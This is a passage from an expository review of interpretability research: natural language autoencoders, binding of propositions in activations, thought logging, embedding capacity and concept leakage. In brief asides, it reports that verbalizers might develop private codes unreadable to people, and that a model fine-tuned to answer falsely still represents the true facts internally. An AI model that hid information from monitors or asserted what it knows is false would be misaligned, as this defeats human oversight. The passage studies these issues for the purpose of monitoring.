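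Claude saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the model is computing. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The summaries' style of short paragraphs and bold topic headings also persists through the later training.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how far the content of Claude's summaries persists through later training. The experimenters altered the summaries, then trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model. When every summary ended with the remark that Carthage must be destroyed, the remark disappeared within 100 steps of later training. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into the body of the summaries, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned the city after 200 steps. Descriptions have a length limit, so words that don't help rebuild the activation take up space that other words could use.

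The training did not remove falsehoods in the same way. In another run, Claude wrote deliberately false summaries. After training, the autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal one, but nearly all its claims were still false.

### Training the two halves together

After the warm start, training no longer needs the summaries. At each step, the verbalizer writes descriptions of a batch of activations, and both halves learn from the results in different ways.

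The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Its input is a description z, its target is the original activation h, and the gradient of the squared error gives the adjustment for each weight. The verbalizer can't learn this way because its output consists of separate words, and "promise" can't be moved slightly toward "purchase" to see whether the error falls. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, which makes outputs more or less likely depending on a reward. The reward for a description is −‖h − R(z)‖², where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Some runs use a logarithmic version.

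For their open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO, which compares several descriptions of the same activation. Suppose four descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.20, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.30. The average is 0.25, so training makes the first two descriptions more likely and the last two less likely. The first and last change most because their errors are furthest from the average. Using the group's average matters because some activations are harder to rebuild than others.

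The reward doesn't require the description to be readable, so the researchers add a penalty for drifting away from the verbalizer's style after the warm start. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages

log(P_now / P_start)

over the tokens that the verbalizer writes. P_now is the probability that the current verbalizer gives to a token, and P_start is the probability it would have given to it after the warm start. If a token's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.5, its term is log 500, or about 6.2. If the probability hasn't changed, the term is 0. Strange strings of tokens therefore have to improve the reconstruction a lot to be worth their penalty. But the penalty applies only to unusual writing, and a false sentence in the usual style costs nothing.

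In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rebuilt the method on Qwen3-8B and multiplied the penalty by 0.01. They trained for 500 steps, with eight descriptions for each of 256 activations per step. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the quality of the writing declined steadily during training, even with a penalty. Informal tests suggest that the logarithm in the reward was partly responsible.

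### How much of the vector survives

The usual measure of success is variance explained, which compares the average error with the error from always guessing the mean activation h̄:

variance explained = 1 − E‖h − R(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Suppose half of the activations are (0.6, 0.8) and half are (0.6, −0.8). The mean is (0.6, 0), so always guessing the mean gives a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64. If the reconstructor returns (0.6, 0.4) for the first kind and (0.6, −0.4) for the second, the squared error is 0.4² = 0.16, and the variance explained is 1 − 0.16/0.64 = 0.75. The score is this high even though the reconstruction is still half as far from the target as the mean is, because the measure uses squared distances. Getting the first coordinate right doesn't raise the score, since the mean already matches it.

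Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a variance explained of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. In the example, 0.36 would correspond to returning (0.6, 0.16) and (0.6, −0.16). Each doubling of the number of training steps adds roughly the same amount to the variance explained. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the variance explained rose from 0.38 to 0.71. A released verbalizer for Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.752 on its training data, according to Hugging Face's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* page.

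Descriptions often become more informative as reconstruction improves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions contained facts that should be in the activations, such as a user's occupation. Scores on all five tests improved with training, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6.

In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, results on every test improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying when a book was written or how the model had solved a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information doesn't help enough with rebuilding the activation, so the verbalizer replaces it with something that helps more.

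The researchers also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one. Their original verbalizer could miss information from other layers, and it sometimes found a model's secret word more reliably in an early layer than in the layer it was trained on. The extra layers made it better at finding those words and at recognizing concepts that the researchers had inserted early in the model. The reconstructor still rebuilt only one layer, because rebuilding more brought no clear benefit.

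### Chalnev's independent version

Chalnev, in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, independently arrived at nearly the same method. "Cycle-consistent" refers to the idea that translating a sentence into another language and back should return roughly the original. Chalnev used Qwen3-8B and trained only small sets of added weights. The warm start used LatentQA questions and prediction of nearby tokens, with no summaries by Claude. Descriptions were limited to 128 tokens, and the reward was the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations.

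That similarity reached about 0.8. This isn't comparable with a variance explained of 0.8, because cosine similarity is raised by whatever all activations have in common. In the two-vector example, the mean explains none of the variance but has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with both activations.

The descriptions were specific enough to identify activations. Chalnev rebuilt 1,000 activations from their descriptions, and in 95.7% of cases the nearest original was the right one. But the descriptions were often wrong about details. For a story problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. It kept the idea of a female character giving someone a number of objects, but changed the character and the objects.

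The descriptions also left out information. For multiplication problems with two-digit answers, a linear probe read the first digit of the answer from the activation every time, but only 52% of the descriptions included it. Linear probes also did better on all six classification tasks. For example, they scored 88.5% against 72.5% when judging sentiment at the last token. Chalnev concludes that a probe is better for someone who already knows what to ask, which is similar to the findings about sparse autoencoders.

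### Other vectors a verbalizer can read

A verbalizer accepts any vector of the right size, including ones that never occurred as activations. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a verbalizer the directions of individual sparse autoencoder features. Its descriptions sometimes matched the texts that activated the feature most, so this might be a low-effort way to label features. They stress that the test was unscientific and that they don't know why it works.

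Lin and Chanin also tried the reverse procedure, giving an existing feature label to the reconstructor, but the resulting vector was almost always very unlike the feature's direction. One possible reason is that the reconstructor was trained on descriptions of whole activations, each several paragraphs long, so a short label for one direction is unfamiliar input.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests word analogies, such as the arithmetic that relates "king" to "queen", and reports that verbalizers preserve some of this structure. It also finds that an autoencoder trained on one model still works on lightly fine-tuned versions, with little loss in variance explained, so developers may not need to train a new one after every small change.

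Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also fine-tuned verbalizers to answer questions, turning them into activation oracles. These oracles did better than ones with no earlier training on activations. However, a simpler preparation, training the model to reproduce the text before an activation, was often competitive and needed less computing power.

### Private codes and copied text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were concerned about two ways the pair could rebuild activations well without describing them. The verbalizer could develop a private code, writing strings that the reconstructor can decode but people can't. Or it could infer the original text and copy it. Because the reconstructor comes from the same model, it could then recompute the activation from that text.

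The researchers expected the warm start to prevent a private code, because the verbalizer begins with readable summaries and the penalty keeps it close to them. The warm start does seem to matter, since in some early runs without it, the text became garbled while variance explained increased. When the researchers paraphrased the final autoencoders' descriptions, they found little sign of a code, though they think one could still emerge with enough training.

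They argue that a description doesn't have enough space to copy the whole text, since it has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts could be longer than that. With limited space, describing what the model is computing might help more than quoting. They found that descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from the text, but say that quoting doesn't dominate.

The argument rules out copying the whole text, but a verbalizer may not need all of it. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, and it explained 64% of the variance. That is within the range Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report for finished autoencoders, although the models differ. An activation evidently depends heavily on the words just before it, and 12 tokens fit easily into a description.

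Lin and Chanin note that descriptions from the released autoencoders usually have two paragraphs about the wider context and a final paragraph about the token itself. The Carthage experimenters trained an autoencoder on only the last paragraph of Claude's summaries, and it explained 0.67 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for one trained on the full summaries.

*NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* (NLA stands for natural language autoencoder) describes a test that reduced the verbalizer's reward for every token it wrote. With a small penalty, descriptions became 28% shorter and variance explained hardly changed. Terser wording may account for some of the reduction in length. With the largest penalty, the verbalizer usually wrote only a few words repeating the end of the text. The reconstructor's weights were accidentally frozen in these runs, but two repeats with normal training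 gave similar results.

How much text a verbalizer copies depends on its input. Bazzani and Mossing's standard descriptions shared an average of 2.8 consecutive tokens with the text. When the verbalizer received activations from 12 consecutive positions, the average rose to 11.2, nearly all 12. That autoencoder explained about 0.8 of the variance, compared with 0.64 for the last 12 tokens alone. The difference of 0.16 presumably comes from the rest of the description, which could concern earlier text or what the model computed from it.

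## Whole propositions in a vector, and how much one vector can hold

Two statements can share every theme and differ only in who did what to whom, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog." *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more worrying pair, a model that plans to deceive its user and a user who plans to deceive the model. A monitor that could only list themes would respond to both in the same way.

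Adding word vectors gives "dog bit man" and "man bit dog" the same vector. If "dog" is (1, 2), "bit" is (2, 2) and "man" is (3, 1), both sentences sum to (6, 5). Longer vectors wouldn't help, because addition gives the same result in any order. Transformers can avoid this problem because they adjust each word's vector to its context before any averaging, so "dog" can have a different vector as the biter than as the victim. The averaged vector then records which thing fills which role, which researchers call binding.

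### Multiplying words by roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gives an exact recipe for binding. Each role gets a vector of its own, and the tensor product of a word and a role multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. A sentence is the sum of these products:

s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

where each f is a word vector (a "filler") and each r is the vector of its role. Let the biter's role be (1, 0) and the victim's role (1, 1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so the table leaves it out.

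| | Product or sum |
|---|---|
| Dog as biter | 1, 0, 2, 0 |
| Man as victim | 3, 3, 1, 1 |
| The dog bit the man | 4, 3, 3, 1 |
| The man bit the dog | 4, 1, 3, 2 |

The two sentences now have different vectors, and simple arithmetic recovers who did what. The numbers in the third row form two pairs, (4, 3) and (3, 1). Subtracting the second number of each pair from the first gives (1, 2), the vector for "dog", which is the biter. The second numbers alone give (3, 1), the vector for "man", who is the victim. The same steps on the last row give the man as the biter and the dog as the victim.

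Subtraction works because (1, −1) has a dot product of 1 with the biter's role and 0 with the victim's. Smolensky proves that such unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The vector in the third row holds the whole statement, but no single number in it stands for the dog or for the biter, so labeling one coordinate as either would be wrong.

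Role vectors can be linearly independent only if each has at least as many numbers as there are roles. With more roles than numbers, each recovered filler contains traces of the others, and recovery gets steadily noisier as roles are added. Smolensky calculates that two random role vectors of length 1, with N numbers each, overlap by √(2/(π(N − 1))) on average. For N = 101 the overlap is about 8%, and the traces could add up to the strength of the correct filler after about 13 roles.

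When a text describes two events, adding their vectors loses track of who did what to whom. The sum of "the dog bit the man" and "the cat bit the mouse" is the same as the sum of "the dog bit the mouse" and "the cat bit the man", because both have a dog and a cat as biters and a man and a mouse as victims. Tensor products can be nested, so one remedy is to bind each whole sentence to a further role, such as "first event". But nesting makes the vectors much longer. If word vectors have 50 numbers and role vectors have 10, a sentence needs 500 numbers and a sentence bound to an event role needs 5,000.

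### Roles in trained models

Modern encoders don't have tensor products built in, but training may produce something similar. Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested this in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, using sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They trained vectors for the words and their roles (subject, verb and object) so that a tensor product, followed by a learned linear map, would approximate each model's vector for the sentence.

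The imitations explained over 90% of the variance for three embedding models and, at the final full stop, over 60% for three language models. Zhang and McCoy also tried the method on small networks trained to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. When they replaced a network's internal vector with the imitation, the network still produced the correct output 99.97% of the time, so the imitation contained the information the network uses.

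The sentence results are less conclusive. With only three slots, a lookup table with a separate vector for every word in every slot could fit equally well, without any general representation of a subject. A high score also doesn't show that reversed sentences are far apart, because most of the variance could come from which people a sentence mentions. But probes identified the subject and the object with high accuracy, so the vectors do encode the roles.

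Whole propositions may not be in the part of an activation that existing tools can put into words. Dawlah and colleagues used sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, varying the grammar so that word order didn't reveal who acted on whom. They then split each end-of-sentence activation into a verbalizable part, which was the closest match they could build from 16 of the word directions used by J-lens, and a remainder.

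In three models, linear probes identified the role with 97.5–98.9% accuracy from the full activation, 57.3–58.7% from the verbalizable part, and 94.9–98.4% from the remainder. Guessing gives 50%, and probes on sixteen random directions were slightly more accurate than those on the verbalizable part, at 58.9–64.3%. J-lens can therefore list the doctor, the nurse and the treatment while the information about who treated whom is elsewhere in the activation.

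The probes depended on the words they were trained on. When Dawlah and colleagues tested them on a pair of people left out of training, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell below chance, even with the full activation. This is compatible with binding, because in a tensor product the weights that detect "dog as biter" depend on the vector for "dog" and needn't work for a new word. But it means that nobody has isolated a single direction here that represents "the one who acts".

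The verbalizable part can still matter for roles. In one model, removing that part's ten most active directions at the person's own token cut accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%, while the model still remembered the people's professions. The other two models showed no such role-specific damage. Dawlah and colleagues suggest running a similar comparison on natural language autoencoders, whose paragraphs can at least express a role.

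### Reading statements out of a language model

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tried to extract complete statements from Tulu-2-13B, an open model whose activations are vectors of 5,120 numbers. Each test text gives the country, occupation and favourite food of two people. A perfect result is a list of six statements, such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

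The method begins with four probes, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. For every country, the country probe stores the average activation for texts that mention it, minus the average over all countries. At each token, the probe picks the country that matches best, or none if every match is weak. Together, the probes find Alice, Bob, Laos and Peru, but not which person lives in which country.

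Earlier work had found that the activation at "Alice" is roughly the sum of a part for the name and a part that marks which pair the name belongs to. The activation at "Laos" contains a corresponding mark. To locate these marks, the researchers took a text with two pairs and moved both names' marks to their midpoint, then did the same for the countries. This erased the difference between the pairs' marks, so the model matched names to countries at chance, with a 0.5 probability of a correct answer.

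They then considered small pushes, x on one name and y on its country, with opposite pushes on the other pair. If F(x, y) is the resulting probability of a correct answer, the matrix

H = ∂²F / ∂x ∂y

records which pairs of pushes restore the link when applied together. The 50 strongest directions in H were enough to carry the binding. Swapping two names' activations along only these directions made the model swap its answers about where the two people lived. Swapping along random directions didn't do this without also swapping the names themselves.

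The last step assigns each country, occupation or food to the name whose mark matches it best. Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and their Spanish translations. The table compares the probes with asking the model directly. Overlap is the number of correct statements divided by the number of distinct statements across the extracted and true lists. If both lists have six statements and five of the extracted ones are correct, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

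| Text | Probes: all six right | Probes: overlap | Asking: all six right | Asking: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Short story | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish story | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Template, told to answer the opposite | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |

Much of the loss on stories seems to come from errors in finding the words rather than in binding them. The four simple probes found every correct value in 99%, 85%, 92% and 88% of stories. If their errors were independent, all four would succeed in about 68% of stories, not far above the 55% for complete lists.

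In the last row, the instruction to answer the opposite changed the model's answers but not the statements in its activations. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. Its answers then scored an overlap of 0, while the probes still reached 0.68. A model can evidently represent the facts of a text while asserting something else, although a model told to answer the opposite is arguably just following instructions.

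These probes have a narrow range. They infer the relation from the kind of word, so they treat any country as a place of residence and would record someone who was born in Peru but lives in Laos as living in both. They also wouldn't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", because they would link the same two words in either case. With just three people instead of two, the measure of binding no longer clearly separated the second from the third.

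An older approach is more flexible about relations. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* wrote each candidate statement as a sentence, such as one giving the amount and colour of liquid in a beaker, and encoded it with a language model. A probe then checked the encoded sentence against the activations for the original text. In principle, this method could test anything that can be written as a sentence, but someone has to suggest the sentence first.

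### More people and more relations

Later work found that binding is less uniform than a single set of marks would imply. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied texts of up to 20 pairs, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". They copied the last token's activation from one text into the processing of another, choosing texts for which different ways of looking up the answer would give different results.

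Models retrieved answers by position ("the second pair"), as earlier studies had concluded, but this was reliable only near the start and end of a long list. In the middle, position explained about 20% of one model's behaviour, and models relied more on the word in the question or on a direct pointer to the answer. A combination of the three mechanisms predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. A method that reads only position marks would therefore work on short lists and probably fail on long ones.

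*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies texts about people and things that have several relations, such as one that mentions a table manufactured in Australia and a brush designed in France. In the middle layers of Llama3-8B, two to five directions were enough to recover an entity index and a relation index for each answer word. The words form a rough grid when plotted along the two main directions, with France in the cell for entity 2 and relation 2. Moving an activation from one cell to the next made the model favour the answer in the new cell, and disturbing these directions reduced accuracy much more than disturbing random ones.

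This is nearly enough for a readable statement, but the grid contains only indices. The cell doesn't contain the words "brush" or "designed in", so a reader has to go back to the text to find out what entity 2 and relation 2 are.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses stories in which objects move between seven boxes. It reports, based on probes of Llama 3.1 70B, that the activation at the last token does not encode the contents of all the boxes. Language models don't need to keep every fact in their latest activation, because their attention layers can fetch information from earlier tokens. Even a perfect description of one activation could therefore leave out most of what the model can use.

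### From a concept to a belief

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the propositions a system represents matter more than its concepts, and that we also need to know the system's attitude toward each proposition. Finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" in a system doesn't reveal whether it represents an order to kill people or an order not to. A system that represents "a war has begun" may believe it, want it, give it some probability or suppose it for the sake of argument. These propositional attitudes, as philosophers call them, lead to very different actions.

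Chalmers proposes the goal of thought logging, which means keeping a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. A chess program's log might list the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the new goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. The log would therefore cover only active or important attitudes.

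No current method comes close to this. Probes need someone to choose the statements beforehand and know whether they are true, which is easy in a board game but hard elsewhere. Sparse autoencoders don't need a prepared list, but they mostly find concepts. Some of their features aren't even concepts. For example, a feature that is active when a model flatters someone might reflect a habit rather than a concept of flattery. Chalmers finds the binding method of Feng and colleagues suggestive because it builds statements from parts, but notes that it is far from open-ended.

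Editing experiments show why it is hard to establish that a model has a belief. Researchers changed a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change affected related answers, as a belief would, and the model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't name the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the tower was in Rome would usually give both answers.

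Chalmers argues that the project can use weaker notions than belief, so it doesn't require AI systems to have minds. A thermostat, for example, represents the current temperature and has a target temperature, and distinguishing the two helps predict what it will do, whether or not it has a mind. This seems reasonable for monitoring, where the goal is prediction. It doesn't settle which attitudes a given model has, and existing methods reveal little about attitudes other than belief.

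### One vector per statement, or one part per kind of meaning

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by splitting a text across several vectors. The sub-sentence encoder gives each proposition its own vector. It processes the sentence once, then averages the vectors of only the words that belong to each proposition. A text about a dog biting a man and a cat biting a mouse gets two vectors, so the pairs can't get mixed up. This method requires more storage and an extra step to find the propositions, and each vector must still record who bit whom.

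In *SBERT Studies Meaning Representations*, Opitz and Frank (2022) divide a single sentence embedding into parts. They train each part on one aspect of meaning, such as who did what or whether something is negated, so that the similarity between two sentences on that part matches how closely graphs of their meanings agree on that aspect. A remaining part is free to hold everything else, and a second training goal keeps the overall similarity close to that of the original encoder. Brinner and Zarrieß apply a similar idea to whole abstracts, with separate embeddings for species and methodology.

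Dividing the embedding into parts makes a similarity score easier to explain. Suppose the first number of an embedding covers topic and the second covers roles, with (10, 1) for "the dog bit the man" and (10, −1) for "the man bit the dog". The cosine is (100 − 1)/101, or about 0.98, of which topic contributes about 0.99 and roles about −0.01. But the role part only helps compare sentences, and doesn't by itself provide words for who did the biting.

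### Counting the bits

One vector could in principle hold several pages of text. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has 65,536 bits. Specifying one of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so the vector has room for about 3,900 tokens. Text is predictable, so a good code would need fewer bits per token.

This is an upper limit for any code, including codes that no search engine could use. If a code used every bit, even a tiny change in the vector would give a different text, but embeddings are useful because similar texts have similar vectors.

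Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, measured how much text a language model can reproduce from one vector. They added a new token to a model's vocabulary and trained only that token's vector, for up to 3,000 steps, to make the model write out a chosen text when given the token. The table shows how many of 20 passages from a blog post each model reproduced exactly. The short passages averaged 23 tokens and the long ones 213.

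| Model | Numbers in the vector | Short passages | Long passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 11 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 15 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 20 | 20 |

The largest model also reproduced all 20 passages from a Spanish university website, which averaged 237 tokens. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) reached 1,568 tokens with the same model. They found that the limit depends less on a text's length than on how hard the text is for the model to predict. This fits the counting argument, because the vector only has to supply what the model can't predict.

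Raw capacity doesn't explain why the smaller models failed. GPT-2's vector has 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number, and a 213-token passage needs only about 3,300 bits with GPT-2's vocabulary, yet GPT-2 reproduced none of the long passages. Either no vector makes the frozen model produce such a passage, or training doesn't find one that does. The larger models also have longer vectors, so the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from that of vector length.

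Finding these vectors is slow, at about two minutes for a long passage with the 8B model. Encoders that compress a text in one pass recover it less accurately. Sastre and Rosá cite one that compressed texts of similar length into a single token and recovered them with a word-overlap score of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect. They couldn't use their own vectors for anything except reproducing the text, so a vector can contain every word of a passage without the model being able to answer a question from it.

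### What similarity and simple readers miss

The two-number embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) also show how an embedding can store a fact that has almost no effect on search results. A probe on the second number can always identify whether the dog or the man did the biting, but the two sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a search that ranks by cosine would treat them as nearly identical. The same may be true of real embeddings. Zhang and McCoy's probes could recover the subject and object from them, but ordinary similarity training doesn't guarantee that swapping the two changes the score much.

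Negation causes similar errors. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tested search models on pairs of documents that differed only in a negation, with a matching query for each document. A model had to rank the right document higher for both queries. Most did no better than random ranking. Models that process the query and document together did best, and those that compare separately computed embeddings did much worse. These results show that the similarity score doesn't use the negation properly, though the embeddings may still encode it.

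The number of coordinates in an embedding also limits which sets of documents a search can return, however the embeddings are trained. Suppose that for any two documents in a collection, some query should return exactly those two. If embeddings had two coordinates and the search used cosine similarity, each document would correspond to a point on a circle, and the two documents closest to any query would be neighbours on that circle. A collection of 46 documents has 1,035 pairs but only 46 pairs of neighbours, so no query could return any of the other 989 pairs.

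Vectors with more coordinates allow queries to return more combinations of documents, but for any fixed number of coordinates, a large enough collection has combinations that no query can return. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this limit in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. They also built a test that looks very easy, using documents that list what people like and queries such as "Who likes apples?" Each query has two correct answers among 50,000 documents. Leading encoders found fewer than 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results, while an old keyword method found nearly all of them.

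These low scores probably have more to do with the encoders' training than with the limit in the proof, because the training hadn't taught them to arrange texts in a way that supports arbitrary combinations. When Weller, Boratko and colleagues ignored the text and adjusted the vectors directly to fit the right answers, they estimated that 1,024 coordinates could handle every pair from about 4 million documents. The encoders therefore had enough coordinates for 50,000 documents.

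A model trained to read embeddings can recover more from them than cosine similarity can, but it still depends on what the encoder kept. In *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer questions about a picture from its embedding alone. Across seven encoders, it scored between 28 and 33 out of 100, compared with 84 for a larger model that saw the picture. Some of that gap must come from the difference in model size.

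When the encoder received the question along with the picture, the best score rose to 66. The embedding then only had to support answering that question, and the encoder may even have computed the answer and stored it. If the same holds for text, Sun and colleagues' answer heads probably miss some details because they read an embedding made before anyone asked a question.

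## Whether a coordinate measures what its question or label says

A written question states what a coordinate is supposed to measure, but what the coordinate does measure depends on how its value is produced. Supporters of question-answering embeddings point out that anyone can read the question. Critics ask whether the answers are right and whether the coordinate also encodes information the question doesn't mention. The same two doubts apply to labels for learned features.

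### How often the language model answers correctly

Benara and colleagues tested the models behind QA-Emb on 54 collections of texts. Each collection had a yes/no question with known answers, such as whether a text contains irony or whether it describes people who need clean water. The models were fairly accurate on average, with GPT-4 slightly ahead. They did worst on "Is the input about math research?", where accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. They wrongly answered yes for most of the texts that were not about math research, which came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and often contained numbers, notation and statistics.

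A coordinate based on these answers would measure something like "contains mathematical material". The question would be a badly misleading description of that coordinate in a collection of scientific papers, but a nearly accurate one in a collection where only the mathematics papers had equations. So a question's accuracy depends on the collection it is applied to.

These models were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. But some errors come from ambiguous wording in the question. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that even "years between 2000 and 2003" doesn't specify whether 2000 and 2003 count. A person might also be unsure whether a statistics paper that proves a theorem is mathematics research.

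A question's weight can be misleading even when its answers are correct. Among the 29 questions in the pruned brain model, one asks whether the sentence mentions a specific location and another asks whether it references one. Their weights are 0.547 and 0.545 of the largest weight. The regression has probably split the effect of location between them, so neither weight shows how much location matters.

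### When a trained head supplies the answer

The heads that Sun and colleagues trained to read answers off an opaque embedding match 96% of GPT-4o-mini's answers, but always answering no would match 88%. For the yes answers, they report a recall of 0.97 (the share of GPT-4o-mini's yeses that the heads reproduce) and a precision of 0.74 (the share of the heads' yeses that GPT-4o-mini agrees with). Together with the number of answers tested, these imply roughly the following counts:

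| | GPT-4o-mini: yes | GPT-4o-mini: no |
|---|---|---|
| Head: yes | 109,000 | 38,000 |
| Head: no | 3,000 | 808,000 |

The heads miss very few correct yeses, but about 38,000 of the 147,000 yeses they output are wrong, or one in four. This is probably partly because yeses were rare, so training gave each one about 7.5 times the weight of a no, which favors outputting yes when the answer is uncertain. These errors affect interpretation because someone who wants to know why two texts are similar looks at the questions where both have a yes.

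Precision could be lower in ordinary use, because half of the texts that Sun and colleagues sampled for each question came from the cluster the question was written for. The heads wrongly output yes in about 4.5% of the cases where the correct answer was no. At the same error rates, if only 1% of the correct answers were yes, 100,000 answers would include about 970 correct yeses and 4,500 wrong ones. Unrelated texts are probably easier to reject, so precision may be higher than this. But the comparison treats GPT-4o-mini's answers as correct, so a head that copied a mistake like the one about mathematics research would still be scored as right.

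A head can use anything in the embedding that tends to accompany a yes. Sun and colleagues show the answers for the title of a trial in which cocoa improved cognitive function in elderly people. The model answers yes when asked whether the research aims to understand or treat neurological conditions, but no when asked whether it focuses on the effects of a specific disease or disorder. They present the first answer as a success because a similar paper about chocolate and blood pressure gets a no. But the title doesn't mention a neurological condition. The head may have learned to say yes to texts about cognition because they usually concern such a condition, and a test on ordinary texts would rarely reveal this.

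### Concept scores that carry something else

Researchers in image recognition call a related problem leakage, in which a concept's score carries information beyond the concept itself. It occurs in concept bottleneck models, which first score an image on a list of concepts, such as "has black wings", and then predict the final answer, such as the species of bird, from those scores. A question-answering embedding with a weighted sum on top has the same structure. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that stores the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because the name helps it predict "male". The score for "young" can still be accurate, so a test of concept accuracy wouldn't detect the leakage.

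The original finding comes from *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021), which used X-rays to predict the severity of osteoarthritis and allowed each model only one of ten medical concepts. Predicting severity from a concept's true value gave an average error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Models that learned the concept and the severity together had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, not much worse than the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. A single score could be this accurate only if it contained information about severity that the concept's true value does not.

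Margeloiu and colleagues found much less of this leakage when they trained the concept scores without reference to the severity. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that it can occur even then. They removed every 4 and 5 from a dataset of handwritten digits, then trained a network to score the remaining digits on "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer was always no, so it gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network predicted odd or even from the two scores with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It could do this because the scores are probabilities, which vary with how much a digit resembles a 4 or a 5.

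Question-answering embeddings that keep probabilities can have the same problem. In QA-Emb's distilled network, probabilities did slightly better than yes/no answers. This could be due to sensible degrees of confidence or to leakage, and the correlation with brain activity doesn't show which. Rounding each answer to 0 or 1 removes most of the extra information from its coordinate, but many rounded answers together can still carry a good deal of it.

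### Removing the extra information

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage is to be expected, because the usual training requires each coordinate to predict its concept but doesn't forbid it to contain anything else. They add a penalty

γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − g(cⱼ))²

where zⱼ is the coordinate for concept j and g(cⱼ) is a fixed value, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Two images that share a concept should then get the same value, and γ sets how strictly training enforces this.

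To measure leakage, they omitted some known image properties from the concept list. They then estimated how much of the uncertainty about those properties the coordinates removed, beyond what the concept labels already removed. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model with the strictest version of their model.

| Images | Leakage: ordinary | Leakage: strict | Task accuracy: ordinary | Task accuracy: strict |
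|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photos) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |

The method works on MPI3D and shows that most of the ordinary model's accuracy came from information outside the listed concepts. It barely reduces leakage on CIFAR-10, which is the closest of the three datasets to a question-answering embedding because a language model wrote its concepts. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is still difficult to remove completely when images vary a lot.

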